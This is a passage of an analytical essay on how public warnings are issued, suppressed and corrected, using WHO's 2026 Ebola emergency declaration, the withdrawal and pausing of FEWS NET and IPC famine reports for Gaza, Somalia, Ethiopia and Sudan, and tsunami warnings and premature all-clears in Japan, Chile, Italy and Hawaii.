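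*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives WHO's reasons for each criterion. WHO judged the event extraordinary on several grounds. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo, though officials suspected that 80 people had died. The eight came from just 13 samples, which suggested that officials were finding only part of the outbreak. Two infected travellers with no apparent link were found in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other. The lack of a vaccine and the fighting in the area made the virus harder to contain. The Kampala cases also showed that the disease had already crossed a border, and WHO argued that finding its true extent would take international coordination.

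In this case, WHO cited its uncertainty about the true number of infections as a reason to act, whereas IPC working groups seem to respond to conflicting data by choosing a lower figure. The cost-loss rule supports WHO's choice, because an epidemic can grow quickly while experts wait for better data, and a declaration does little harm unless other governments respond with travel bans. Hunger also worsens while analysts wait, but usually more slowly.

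The first version of WHO's statement wrongly included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The declaration did not depend on that patient, so it remained in effect.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that this was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. On 22 May, WHO issued *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which gave different recommendations to countries at different levels of risk. WHO rated the risk "very high" for Congo, "high" for Uganda and the neighbouring countries, and "low" everywhere else. This grading provided much of the detail that a yes-or-no alarm leaves out.

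WHO told Congo and Uganda to log every alert and investigate it within 24 hours, monitor patients' contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. It told neighbouring countries to treat even one suspected case, or a cluster of unexplained deaths, as a health emergency. These instructions addressed the earlier failure to follow up cases that had tested negative for the Zaire species. WHO also asked researchers to check the accuracy of the RadiOne kits that laboratories were using in place of GeneXpert.

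WHO's main message to other countries was to keep flights running. On 17 May it had said that border closures and travel restrictions usually "have no basis in science". That goes too far, given the modelling from Canada that found some benefit from restrictions during COVID-19. In its recommendations of 22 May, WHO said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry.

After the committee's second meeting, on 18 August, Tedros again decided that the epidemic was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, but the committee called the epidemic's growth in Congo "of grave concern". After a third meeting, on 17 November, Tedros kept the emergency in force. By 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola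 response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The formal level of alarm was the same as when there were eight confirmed cases.

WHO could not convey that growth by declaring a pandemic emergency, the higher level, because that requires wide spread across several countries, or a high risk of it, and nearly all the cases were in Congo. Critics of the response had to describe the growth in words instead. On 24 August, about 100 days after the declaration, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response warned in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that this could become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history. It called for more money, better access to tests and treatments, and closer coordination. Tedros had declared the emergency within two days, but the declaration did not oblige any government to provide what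 the panel called for.

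## How finished warnings are silenced: famine reports from Gaza to Somalia

Governments can ignore an emergency that WHO declares, but the declaration stays on the public record. Famine analysts have also faced governments that try to suppress the warning itself. A host government can keep surveyors out or leave the process that produces the figures. A funder can ask for a report to be withdrawn, stop funding the next one, or drop a country from coverage. Governments that hide an outbreak stop the news before outside experts see it, but in most of these famine cases the analysts had already published or had the means to.

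### The North Gaza alert of December 2024

In early October 2024 the Israeli army began a large operation in North Gaza, the northernmost governorate of the Gaza Strip, and very little food got in afterwards. In November, FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people there had gone at least 40 days without food deliveries. FEWS NET's analysts could no longer collect data in the area, so they inferred from the length of the blockade that deaths were probably rising towards the famine threshold of two per 10,000 people a day. They planned to assess the area with the IPC and its Famine Review Committee, but urged governments not to wait for the result.

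In a second alert on Monday 23 December, FEWS NET now put the remaining population at 65,000 to 75,000. Unless Israel changed its policy, the analysts expected two to 15 people a day to be dying of hunger and related illness at some point between January and March, according to the Associated Press report *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction*, published in Asharq Al-Awsat.

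The next day Jacob Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, wrote on X that the population figure was "outdated and inaccurate" and that issuing such a report was irresponsible. He put the number of civilians left at 7,000 to 15,000. FEWS NET took the alert down that night, according to Jewish Insider's *USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism*. On Thursday the Associated Press found that the alert was missing from the main updates on the website, though its link still worked.

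USAID told the Associated Press that it had "asked to retract the report", but told Jewish Insider that it had asked for the alert to be made more accurate, and that FEWS NET's team had taken it down "until further notice" to fix the population data. In both accounts, USAID officials had read the alert before publication and objected to the population figures, and FEWS NET had published it anyway.

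### How much the population figure mattered

The famine threshold for deaths is a rate, so the number of deaths it implies depends on how many people are there.

| People remaining | Deaths a day at the famine threshold |
|---|---|
| 75,000 (FEWS NET's highest figure) | 15 |
| 65,000 (FEWS NET's lowest figure) | 13 |
| 15,000 (Lew's highest figure) | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2 |
| 7,000 (Lew's lowest figure) | 1.4 |

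FEWS NET's forecast of two to 15 deaths a day matches the famine threshold for any population from 10,000 to 75,000. Its analysts seem to have allowed for uncertainty about the population from the start, and FEWS NET stated in the alert that the famine assessment held even if only 10,000 people remained. That answers most of Lew's objection, but not the possibility that fewer than 10,000 remained.

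But a smaller population would also have had more food per person. Aid groups said that only about a dozen trucks of food and water had got through since October. If each truck carried 15 tonnes of food and a person needs half a kilogram a day, the trucks would have fed 4,500 people for the 80 days or so up to the alert. That is about 6 per cent of the food needed by 70,000 people, 45 per cent for 10,000 and 64 per cent for 7,000. If Lew's figures were right, the shortage would have been less severe and had fewer victims. Even 7,000 people would have gone short unless they had food stored at home, but USAID had good reason to question the population estimate.

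### Interference or correction?

The main evidence for political interference is that the US government had a stake in whether a famine was declared. It was Israel's main arms supplier. In October it had given Israel 30 days to let in more aid or face consequences, but it later decided not to act, saying that Israel was making improvements. A famine alert blaming a "near-total blockade" contradicted that explanation. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, told the Associated Press that USAID seemed to be letting politics interfere with experts who were meant to be independent of it. Scott Paul of Oxfam America accused Lew of using political power to undermine the agency, but took no position on whether the data were right.

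This may have been a legitimate correction, because people were leaving North Gaza quickly and nobody could count them. USAID says it raised the discrepancies before Lew spoke. It also complained that FEWS NET had published without waiting for a review committee. That complaint had some merit, because earlier in 2024 the Famine Review Committee had found FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza not "plausible".

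Better evidence could help separate these explanations. The dated comments USAID sent before publication would show whether its staff had asked for specific changes to the data, but they would not settle the matter, since the embassy could have complained privately before Lew did so in public. Comparing Gaza with other countries would help more. Population figures are also poor in Sudan, where the war has driven millions from their homes. If USAID had asked FEWS NET to withdraw alerts there for the same reason, the request over Gaza would look routine.

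An agency that withdraws a report to correct it should publish a corrected version, as the IPC did for Somalia in 2026. In September, IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) warned that displaced people in Baidoa, a city in the south, faced famine if there were severe floods. By November the floods had not come, and IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) ended the famine warning, explaining that the worst case had not happened. The new report used data collected since August and cut the national estimate of people in crisis or worse from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. Readers can still find the September warning in the IPC's archive.

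The data problem in North Gaza was real, but withdrawing the alert was a poor way to handle it. FEWS NET could have put Lew's estimate at the top of the page and shown how the forecast changed at 15,000, 10,000 and 7,000 people. That would have answered the technical objection without removing a warning about people who had almost no food. Because USAID chose withdrawal and its government had a political interest in the result, interference is the more likely explanation for what the agency did after publication, even if its earlier comments were sincere.

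### Shutting down the whole network

Within weeks of that dispute, the new Trump administration froze foreign aid and FEWS NET went offline. Users lost access to existing maps and data as well as new forecasts. FEWS NET later called this a "brief pause", while NPR reported that it lasted six months. FEWS NET lists no *Food Assistance Outlook Briefs* between November 2024 and August 2025. These briefs estimate needs about seven months ahead, so aid agencies planning shipments for late 2025 did not have the estimates at the usual time.

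The freeze covered foreign aid in general, so it was probably not meant to hide any particular famine. The motive made little difference to people who relied on the forecasts. The shutdown stopped all the warnings, whereas withdrawing an alert removes only one.

After the relaunch, FEWS NET's reports were missing only for some places. It has not reported on Gaza since the autumn of 2025, shortly after the IPC found famine there. NPR reported the halt but gave no reason for it.

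### The pause on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen

In early August 2026 Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who runs the charity Refugees International, checked FEWS NET's map on a flight to Somalia. The map showed the country only as a grey outline. FEWS NET published no update on Somalia after July, and on 14 August it left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular brief on peak food needs.

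The timing was bad for Somalia. The last full forecast, FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), used information up to 25 June. It warned of famine between October and January in farming areas of four regions, most riverside areas and four settlements for displaced people if floods were as extensive as those of 1997 or 2019, though the analysts thought smaller floods more likely. The months that followed were the time to update the flood forecast and move food before roads flooded.

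That report also corrected a warning from the spring, when FEWS NET had said that parts of three southern regions could face famine between June and September if the harvest failed. A spokesperson, Hannah Button, said that famine "could rapidly emerge" there, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). The harvest was poor but did not fail, and FEWS NET reported in June that the scenario had not materialised. When reporting pauses, analysts can't make such corrections, so an outdated alarm can stay in place and a new danger can go unreported.

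The omissions also distort the total. In June, FEWS NET (2026) expected 115 to 125 million people in the countries it covers to need food aid in December, with Yemen accounting for more than 10 per cent of that total and Afghanistan for 5 to 10 per cent. It forecast at least 6 million in Somalia at the late-2026 peak. Even on the lowest of these figures, the three countries account for about 23 million people, so leaving them out would make the number in need seem to fall by about a fifth.

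The State Department told NPR that coverage of individual countries had always varied with need, policy priorities, access, cost and other factors. Need does not explain the pause on Somalia, because FEWS NET expected more people there to need help than a year earlier. It might explain a little of the pause on Afghanistan, where the number was expected to fall. It does not explain the pause on Yemen, where the number was expected to stay about the same and FEWS NET's *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026) had just forecast continuing phase 4 conditions. Access is difficult in all three countries, but it was also difficult in June, when FEWS NET was still reporting on them. Cost and policy priorities are therefore the likelier explanations.

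Konyndyk thinks the administration did not want its own analysts to document the damage from its aid cuts. In January it had frozen nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid. The World Food Programme, which had fed about 2 million Somalis a month with American help, was now giving half rations to 350,000, according to Konyndyk. This motive is plausible, and the administration had cut aid to all three countries. But no public document confirms the motive, and the administration also cut aid to countries that FEWS NET continued to cover.

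The Rockefeller Foundation, other organisations and former USAID staff publicly criticised the pause. On 31 August the State Department told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, but it is unclear whether it did. FEWS NET was still operating in November, when it published a new forecast for Ethiopia. The IPC published its own reports on Somalia and Afghanistan that autumn, but these are not evidence that FEWS NET had resumed reporting on those countries.

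### Host governments that leave the process

A host government usually controls the roads, the permits and a seat in the national working group, though it does not pay for the analysis. *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2020) compared Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen and found political pressure on both data collection and analysis, so a lack of evidence can itself be a result of politics. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), Alex de Waal argues that modern famines come mostly from the decisions of governments and armies, with drought playing a smaller part. If he is right, a famine finding would often implicate the same officials who decide whether surveyors may travel, which may explain the pressure.

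In June 2021, while Ethiopia's government was fighting a war in the northern region of Tigray, the IPC published an estimate that about 350,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas were in phase 5. The Famine Review Committee warned of a risk of famine. The government did not endorse the figures, and IPC analysis in the country stopped. That September the government expelled seven senior UN officials, accusing them of meddling in its affairs.

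FEWS NET kept reporting on Ethiopia because it can publish without a government's agreement. In November 2026 it forecast that drought and fighting would push parts of Tigray, Amhara and Afar into phase 4 early in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026).

Sudan's government tried something similar with less success. In the summer of 2024 the Famine Review Committee examined two analyses of camps near El Fasher in Darfur, one from FEWS NET and one from the national working group. On 1 August it concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for people displaced by the war. On 23 December, the day of FEWS NET's second alert on North Gaza, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the IPC. According to Reuters, the minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined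 Sudan's sovereignty. The IPC still published its next report the following day, finding famine in five areas.

One likely reason for the difference is that Sudan's government did not control much of the territory in question. The opposing Rapid Support Forces held most of Darfur, so the government could not cut off all information from there. The IPC also had outside reviewers who could assess the evidence without the government's agreement.

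The IPC has continued to cover Sudan. In October 2026 it warned of worsening conditions in Darfur and Kordofan, including in areas at risk of famine, according to Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026). In May it had counted nearly 19.5 million people in crisis or worse, 135,000 of them in phase 5. Coverage is uneven, though. FSNWG (2026), a food security working group for eastern Africa, used a Sudan analysis that covered only 56 of 195 localities and 8.3 million of the country's 47.5 million people, and warned that its regional total was probably too low as a result.

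### A second issuer

FEWS NET and the IPC have repeatedly covered for each other, because different people can silence them.

| Warning cut off | Who did it | Who could still report |
|---|---|---|
| IPC analysis in Ethiopia, 2021 | Host government | FEWS NET |
| IPC cooperation in Sudan, 2024 | Host government | IPC, without the government; FEWS NET |
| North Gaza alert, 2024 | USAID, the funder | IPC |
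| All FEWS NET reports, 2025 | US government, through the aid freeze | IPC |
| Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, 2026 | State Department, the funder | IPC, but only for part of Yemen |

The replacement is seldom complete. The IPC's autumn reports covered Somalia, and IPC's *Acute malnutrition reaches record levels amid severe acute food insecurity* (2026) covered Afghanistan. In Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls much of the country, the IPC's 2026 analysis covered only the areas held by the internationally recognised government. It found about 5 million people there in crisis or worse, 47 per cent of those areas' population, according to FAO (2026). FEWS NET had expected more than 11.5 million people in Yemen to be in need. The two figures are for different months, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Without FEWS NET, the published total probably left out more than half of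 the people it had counted in Yemen.

The gap is also easy to overlook. NPR, citing the UN, described the 5 million as nearly half of Yemen's population, but that share applies only to the government-held areas.

A second warning body helps most when unrelated causes silence it and the first. If each body falls silent in one crisis in ten, for independent reasons, both fall silent in one in a hundred. At the same rate, if half of each body's silences come from something that stops both, such as a siege that keeps out every surveyor, both fall silent in slightly more than one in twenty. FEWS NET and the IPC share several such weaknesses. They use the same phases and often the same surveys, and the United States has helped to pay for both. An aid cut in Washington or a closed road in Darfur can therefore disrupt both at once.

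### Published methods and remote data

Published thresholds let outsiders judge the dispute over the North Gaza alert, though they did not keep it on the website. Anyone who knows the threshold for deaths can check how the forecast changes with the population, as in the table above. The alert had also been public for a day, so journalists could quote it after it came down, and USAID's request drew more attention to the warning. A pause in reporting draws less attention because there is no forecast to quote. FEWS NET's regular schedule revealed the 2026 pause, since users knew when to expect a report and could see that it was missing.

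Satellite images, rainfall records and market prices help when surveyors can't get in. In 2024, FEWS NET's reports helped USAID choose towns and counties for food airdrops in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, NPR reports. Such data show a failed harvest or a blocked road better than they show how many children are malnourished or how many people have died. They can also give poor counts of people in a war zone. Estimates of North Gaza's population that December ranged from 7,000 to 75,000, and a funder who wants to challenge a forecast will look for that kind of uncertainty.

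### Review by people the funder does not employ

FEWS NET's contractors did their analysis independently, and its website carries a disclaimer that its information is not the official view of the US government. This arrangement let the analysts publish the alert over USAID's objections, but it did not prevent USAID from asking for its retraction the next day.

The Famine Review Committee offers better protection, because its members do not work for FEWS NET's funder and have ruled both for and against FEWS NET. When it supported FEWS NET's finding on Zamzam, Sudan's government found the warning harder to dismiss. But a review takes weeks, and an early warning is meant to arrive before the evidence is complete. If USAID had required a full review before every alert, it would have had another way to delay alerts.

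It would be better to publish first and review afterwards. FEWS NET would issue the alert on its own authority, and a funder or government that disputed it would send written objections to the committee. The alert would stay online during the review, with the objections attached, and only the committee could recommend withdrawing it. In the North Gaza case, the committee could have compared the two population estimates and their sources, and readers would have seen both.

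This would not have helped Somalia in 2026, when there was no new report to review. Protection against a pause has to come from the way the work is funded. For example, several donors could jointly fund a fixed list of countries for several years, so that no single donor could remove one. The IPC already has several donors, but adding more would not remove the pressure on it. In 2025 Israel threatened to urge the donors to stop funding the IPC unless it retracted its famine finding for Gaza.

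## Issuing, correcting and cancelling tsunami warnings

Tsunami forecasters have to publish within minutes, using a first estimate of the earthquake that may be badly wrong, and correct it while people are already evacuating, whereas analysts preparing a famine forecast for the coming winter can take a day to check a population figure. A tsunami warning can fail even if nobody suppresses it, because the correction can come after the wave or officials can send people home too soon.

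### How forecasters build a warning

The location of the earthquake is the most reliable early information. Seismic waves travel through rock dozens of times faster than a tsunami crosses the sea, so instruments in several places can fix the location within minutes. That gives the arrival time, because a tsunami's speed in the open ocean depends only on the depth of the water:

*v* = √(*gd*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *d* the depth. In water 4,000 metres deep, the speed is about 710 kilometres an hour. The height of the wave depends on how far the seabed rose or fell, which is much harder to work out.

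The first message about a tsunami can contain little information. The National Tsunami Warning Center in Palmer, Alaska, the second US warning centre, covers Alaska, Canada and the US mainland. It issued *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026) six minutes after an earthquake near the western Aleutian Islands on 29 November 2026. The message gave a magnitude of 7.5 and the times when waves would reach three islands, but no wave heights. Waves were due at the first island, Shemya, 38 minutes after the earthquake. An hour after the first message, in the centre's *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2026), forecasters cut the magnitude to 7.4, lowered the warning to an advisory and ruled out a threat to other coasts. By their revised timings, waves should have reached Shemya 35 minutes before this message and were due at Adak, the next island, as it was issued.

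People on the nearest coasts have to act on the first message, which rests on the least evidence. The biggest earthquakes are the hardest to measure quickly. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the agency's three-minute method measures vibrations lasting up to about five seconds each. Above about magnitude 8, these hardly get stronger as the earthquake gets bigger, and the extra energy goes into much slower vibrations. An error of one unit of magnitude puts the energy estimate off by a factor of about 32.

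| Earthquake | First magnitude | Final or latest magnitude | Energy compared with the first estimate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumatra, 2004 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 45 times as much |
| Japan, 2011 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 45 times as much |
| Kamchatka, 2025 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 16 times as much |
| Aleutians, November 2026 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 times as much |

The worst underestimates of earthquake magnitude came before the two deadliest tsunamis of this century, so an early estimate is most likely to cause a miss when the danger is greatest. Early estimates can also be too high for smaller earthquakes. In July 2026, New Zealand's emergency agency lowered a tsunami warning to an advisory because a magnitude 5.9 earthquake on the South Island was smaller than the agency had first thought, according to CNA's *New Zealand downgrades tsunami alert after quake* (2026).

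Over the next half hour or so, seismologists work out how the fault slipped. Sideways movement usually lifts little water. In December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in California triggered a tsunami warning within minutes. The fault had moved sideways, no dangerous wave came, and the centre cancelled the warning about an hour later. By then, phone alerts had told millions of people outside the hazard zone to move to higher ground, because the centre's software could target only whole counties. The National Tsunami Hazard Mitigation Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) links the alerts to needless evacuations and car crashes.

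Sensors in the ocean then measure the wave itself. Once forecasters add data from buoys and tide gauges, their predictions come within 10 to 20 per cent of the measured wave heights, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii. Tide gauges also show when the waves are dying down, so officials can lower or cancel the warning.

### From a traffic jam to sensors on the seabed

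The needless evacuation of Hawaii in May 1986 helped persuade NOAA to develop deep-ocean sensors. Forecasters knew the size of the earthquake but could not measure the tsunami in the open ocean.

NOAA detects tsunamis with pressure gauges on the seabed, which in effect weigh the water above them. A tsunami in deep water may be only a few centimetres high, but it moves the whole depth of the ocean for many minutes, while ordinary waves barely affect the bottom. When the pressure departs from the expected tide by the equivalent of about 3 centimetres of water, the gauge starts sending detailed readings by sound to a buoy on the surface, which relays them by satellite. These buoys let officials call off the alert of November 2003.

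The network has gaps. Honolulu Civil Beat (2025) reports that 50 such buoys were monitoring the Pacific in 2023, and that one off the island of Hawaii had been adrift since May 2025. Winter seas make repairs difficult, and fishing nets snag some buoys. A deep-ocean reading does not show exactly what a wave will do in a particular harbour. The only coastal gauges between the western Pacific and Hawaii are at Midway and French Frigate Shoals. A wave that reaches French Frigate Shoals is an hour or less from Kauai, which leaves too little time to start an evacuation or change its boundaries. Telephone companies could add pressure sensors to new undersea cables for 10 to 20 per cent more than the normal cost, but governments and companies would have to agree on who pays.

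Losing seismic data could also slow the first bulletin. After the Palmer centre stopped receiving data from the Alaska Earthquake Center, The Daily World reported a rough estimate that detecting an earthquake in the affected area would take 15 minutes longer. The six-minute bulletin of November 2026 suggests that the loss does not delay every warning, though one earthquake is little evidence.

### A forecast with nobody to receive it

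On 26 December 2004, 15 minutes after the Sumatra earthquake, the Pacific centre sent a bulletin that put the magnitude at 8.0 and correctly told Pacific countries that they faced no destructive tsunami. About an hour after the earthquake, forecasters raised the estimate to 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. By then, waves had already struck Sumatra and were about an hour from Sri Lanka, where they killed more than 30,000 people.

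The low magnitude estimate was only part of the failure. The centre's members had set it up to serve the Pacific, so it had no agreed recipients for its warnings in most countries around the Indian Ocean. To act on even a perfect forecast, Sri Lanka would have needed an office in Colombo that was open on a Sunday morning, had the authority to clear beaches and could reach the people on them. Staff in Hawaii learned from news reports that people were dying, and then tried to reach governments through diplomats.

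The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami took hours to reach East Africa, which left time for warnings to save lives. Kenyan officials cleared beaches after hearing the news, and one person died in Kenya. Nearly 300 died in Somalia, which was closer to the earthquake and had no working national government to warn people. Countries around the Indian Ocean have since built their own warning system, with forecasts from Australia, India and Indonesia.

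### Japan's forecast in 2011

Japan had a dense network of instruments, a database of simulated tsunamis and a public that knew how to respond. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first warning three minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, then raised the forecast twice.

| Time | Main new evidence | Forecast for Miyagi | Forecast for Iwate and Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.46 | Earthquake | – | – |
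| 14.50 | Magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15.14 | A buoy 10 km offshore showed the sea rising fast | Over 10 m | 6 m |
| 15.31 | More buoys and coastal gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

Researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the area, so the agency accepted the estimate of 7.9. A slower, more accurate method should have given a figure after 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the seismometers it needed. The agency worked out a magnitude of 8.8 only after about 50 minutes, from instruments around the world. Marks left by the water at Ofunato, in Iwate, showed that the tsunami had reached 16 metres.

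The first forecast may have led to deaths, because someone behind a high seawall could reasonably have thought the wall would stop a three-metre wave. Akira Nagai, a senior official at the agency, said that the mistake "led to a slow evacuation" (Cyranoski, *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*). In its report, the agency says only that the forecast possibly contributed to delays, and acknowledges that announcing early measurements, including a wave of 0.2 metres, may have misled people into thinking the tsunami was small. Nobody knows how many people stayed because of either figure.

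The higher forecast issued at 15.14 could help only people who heard about it. The earthquake had cut the power in many places, and people who had already decided to stay might not have checked again. The agency concluded that the first warning must not be too low, because people may not receive a later one.

### Words instead of numbers

Since March 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency has checked whether its first estimate of an earthquake's magnitude may be too low. If so, forecasters base the warning on the largest earthquake they think possible in that area, and describe the expected tsunami as "huge" (over 3 metres) or "high" (1 to 3 metres) instead of giving a specific height. The headline may compare it to the 2011 tsunami. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, when they have a more reliable magnitude, they publish heights in metres.

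This makes sense because a height such as "3 metres" looks like a measurement, and people compare it with their seawall. "Huge" gives them no number to compare and makes it clear what to do. In November 2026, the Palmer centre said of coasts outside the Aleutians that the danger "is being evaluated", which also conveys uncertainty but doesn't tell people whether to leave, wait or carry on as normal.

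When it is confident of the magnitude, the agency now also uses five height classes instead of eight and announces the top of the class. For example, it announces a computed height of 1.1 metres as "3 metres". Most waves will therefore be smaller than the announced height even when the forecast is right. After the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, Japan announced waves of up to 3 metres, and the largest measured there was about 1.3 metres. That was within the class, but many people probably thought the warning was wrong by more than half.

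While a major warning is in force, the agency no longer publishes measurements of a metre or less. It announces only that it is "currently observing" a tsunami. This withholds accurate information that people might want, to stop them from drawing the wrong conclusion. The agency published the rule in advance and applies it to every tsunami, so it cannot easily use the rule to hide a particular event. It still publishes larger measurements, which limits the harm to people's understanding.

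### All-clears that come too soon

If officials send no warning, people have to rely on their own judgement, but a wrong all-clear can persuade them to give up precautions they have already taken. The first wave is often not the largest, and dangerous waves can keep arriving for hours.

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off central Chile at 3.34 a.m. on 27 February 2010. The navy's oceanographic service, which was responsible for tsunami warnings, issued an alert and cancelled it before 5 a.m. President Michelle Bachelet, relying on what officials had told her, played down the danger on the radio while large waves were still reaching parts of the coast. The tsunami killed roughly 150 to 180 people. Many of them, including campers on a low river island at Constitución, were caught in the first half hour, so the cancellation can't have caused their deaths. It is unclear how many other deaths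 it caused.

Prosecutors charged several former officials, including the former heads of the emergency office and the navy's oceanographic service, with negligent homicide. The criminal case ended in 2016 without a verdict, after the defendants agreed to pay compensation to victims' families. Chile also rebuilt its warning system. After a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in 2015, officials quickly ordered about a million people away from the coast, and about 15 people died in the earthquake and tsunami.

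The 2018 disaster at Palu, in Indonesia, was mainly a miss, although many accounts describe it, too, as a wrong all-clear. The tsunami arrived too fast for any warning based on the earthquake to clear the shore. The national meteorological agency issued a warning five minutes after the magnitude 7.5 earthquake and ended it about half an hour later. Videos suggest that the waves reached the city within about ten minutes of the earthquake, so they had already done most of their damage when the warning ended. Ending it was still a mistake, because the agency had no working gauge in Palu. The nearest usable one, about 200 kilometres away, showed a rise of 6 centimetres but could not show what was happening inside Palu's long, narrow bay.

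The best-known wrong all-clear was for an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had been shaking the city for months when a technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, began predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. Officials reported him to the authorities for spreading alarm. On 31 March 2009 the government's expert commission on major risks met in the city, partly to calm the public. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people should have a glass of wine. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead would normally have slept outdoors after a strong tremor but had stayed in bed because of the reassurance.

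In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that judgment in 2015. It was sensible to treat them differently. The scientists were right that seismologists can't predict individual earthquakes and that a large one was unlikely on any given night, even during a run of small tremors. De Bernardinis had turned "unlikely" into "no danger" and given a false scientific reason for it.

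These cases probably make officials reluctant to end a warning. They may face prosecution if they end it too early, but can expect only complaints if they keep families in a car park for three more hours. The same fear can encourage warnings based on weak evidence. In early 2013, a few months after the first L'Aquila verdict, Italian officials alerted residents of Garfagnana, in Tuscany, to a possible strong earthquake. Thousands spent the night outdoors, and no strong earthquake came that night. The officials may have acted the same way without the verdict, and a night outdoors is a minor hardship if the risk was real. But if courts punish only missed disasters, officials have little personal reason to consider the harm false alarms do. Protecting people who give an honest probability, as the Italian appeal court did, reduces that pressure.

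### Hawaii and the Kamchatka earthquake

Hawaii's officials faced that choice on 29 July 2025. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka struck at 1.25 p.m. Hawaiian time, almost six hours before the first waves were due. The Pacific centre issued a warning at 2.43 p.m., forecasting waves of 0.9 to 3 metres in exposed harbours facing north and north-west. Sirens sounded across the state about once an hour until 6.45 p.m.

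Gauges measured tsunami heights of 1.7 metres at Kahului on Maui, 1.5 at Hilo, 1.2 at Haleiwa on Oahu and 0.9 at Hanalei on Kauai, according to Businger. Flooding was limited to harbours and car parks on northern shores, and the south shores had no discernible tsunami. Nobody in Hawaii reported a serious injury from the waves.

The forecast was right, though the top of its range was nearly twice the largest wave measured. Three of the four waves were over a metre, the height at which the Pacific centre's forecast band for a serious threat to land begins. The warning therefore looks like a false alarm only if it is judged by damage rather than by the size of the waves.

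Businger blames the emergency managers, who kept the whole state under the same order and did not ease it as the evening went on, although the Pacific centre had identified the north and west shores as most exposed. People near Waikiki, on the south shore, sat in traffic to escape a wave that did not arrive. He wants sirens and evacuation orders tied to particular zones, with updates that let people go home earlier.

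A reader replied under his article that tsunamis from the north have reached Hawaii's south shores before. Forecasters at Palmer also warn in their bulletins that waves can wrap around islands and threaten coasts facing any direction. Laura Kong, of the International Tsunami Information Center, told Honolulu Civil Beat that a very specific order might confuse people who were panicking and had heard only part of the message. She thought the simple system had "more or less worked".

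The city also defended the evacuation. Jennifer Walter, deputy director of Honolulu's emergency department, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (*New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response*, 2026) that officials had moved people out of danger quickly at a busy time of day. The city's official review partly supports her. Angarone reports that nobody died in the evacuation and that traffic in the main evacuation zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due. But besides the unnecessary traffic, the review found that state announcements had interrupted the mayor's briefings.

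Businger makes a stronger case about communication than about which shores to evacuate. Before the waves arrived, nobody could be sure that the south shore was safe, and an evacuation order confined to the northern shores would have relied on a forecast that had not been checked against any nearby gauge. But even without a better forecast, officials could have told people in tall buildings to go upstairs and people outside the evacuation zone to stay where they were.

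The centre lowered the warning to an advisory more than three hours after the first waves. The Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *Tsunami Warning downgraded to Advisory* (2025) then told people they could go home but should take extreme care near the water. Kauai gave the all-clear for its evacuation zones at 11.15 p.m., and the centre kept the advisory there until 9 a.m., according to the Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *9:00 A.M., July 30, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Advisory cancelled* (2025). Ending the warning in stages let residents sleep at home while still cautioning them about the water. Kong said that emergency officials are reluctant to cancel a warning unless they are certain that nothing will happen. Waiting three hours was cautious but defensible, since later waves can be larger and most businesses had closed for the night.

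### One forecast and many national warnings

The Pacific centre issues warnings for Hawaii directly because Hawaii is an American state. Since 2014 it has sent other countries only forecasts, in "threat messages", and they issue their own alerts and all-clears. Snider (2026), in *U.S. Tsunami Warning Center 2025 Recap*, counts 68 threat messages to other countries in 2025. The two US centres also sent 89 warnings, advisories and watches to American coasts, and 334 statements that there was no tsunami danger. Those statements replace the silence that worried people in Hawaii after the 2006 earthquake.

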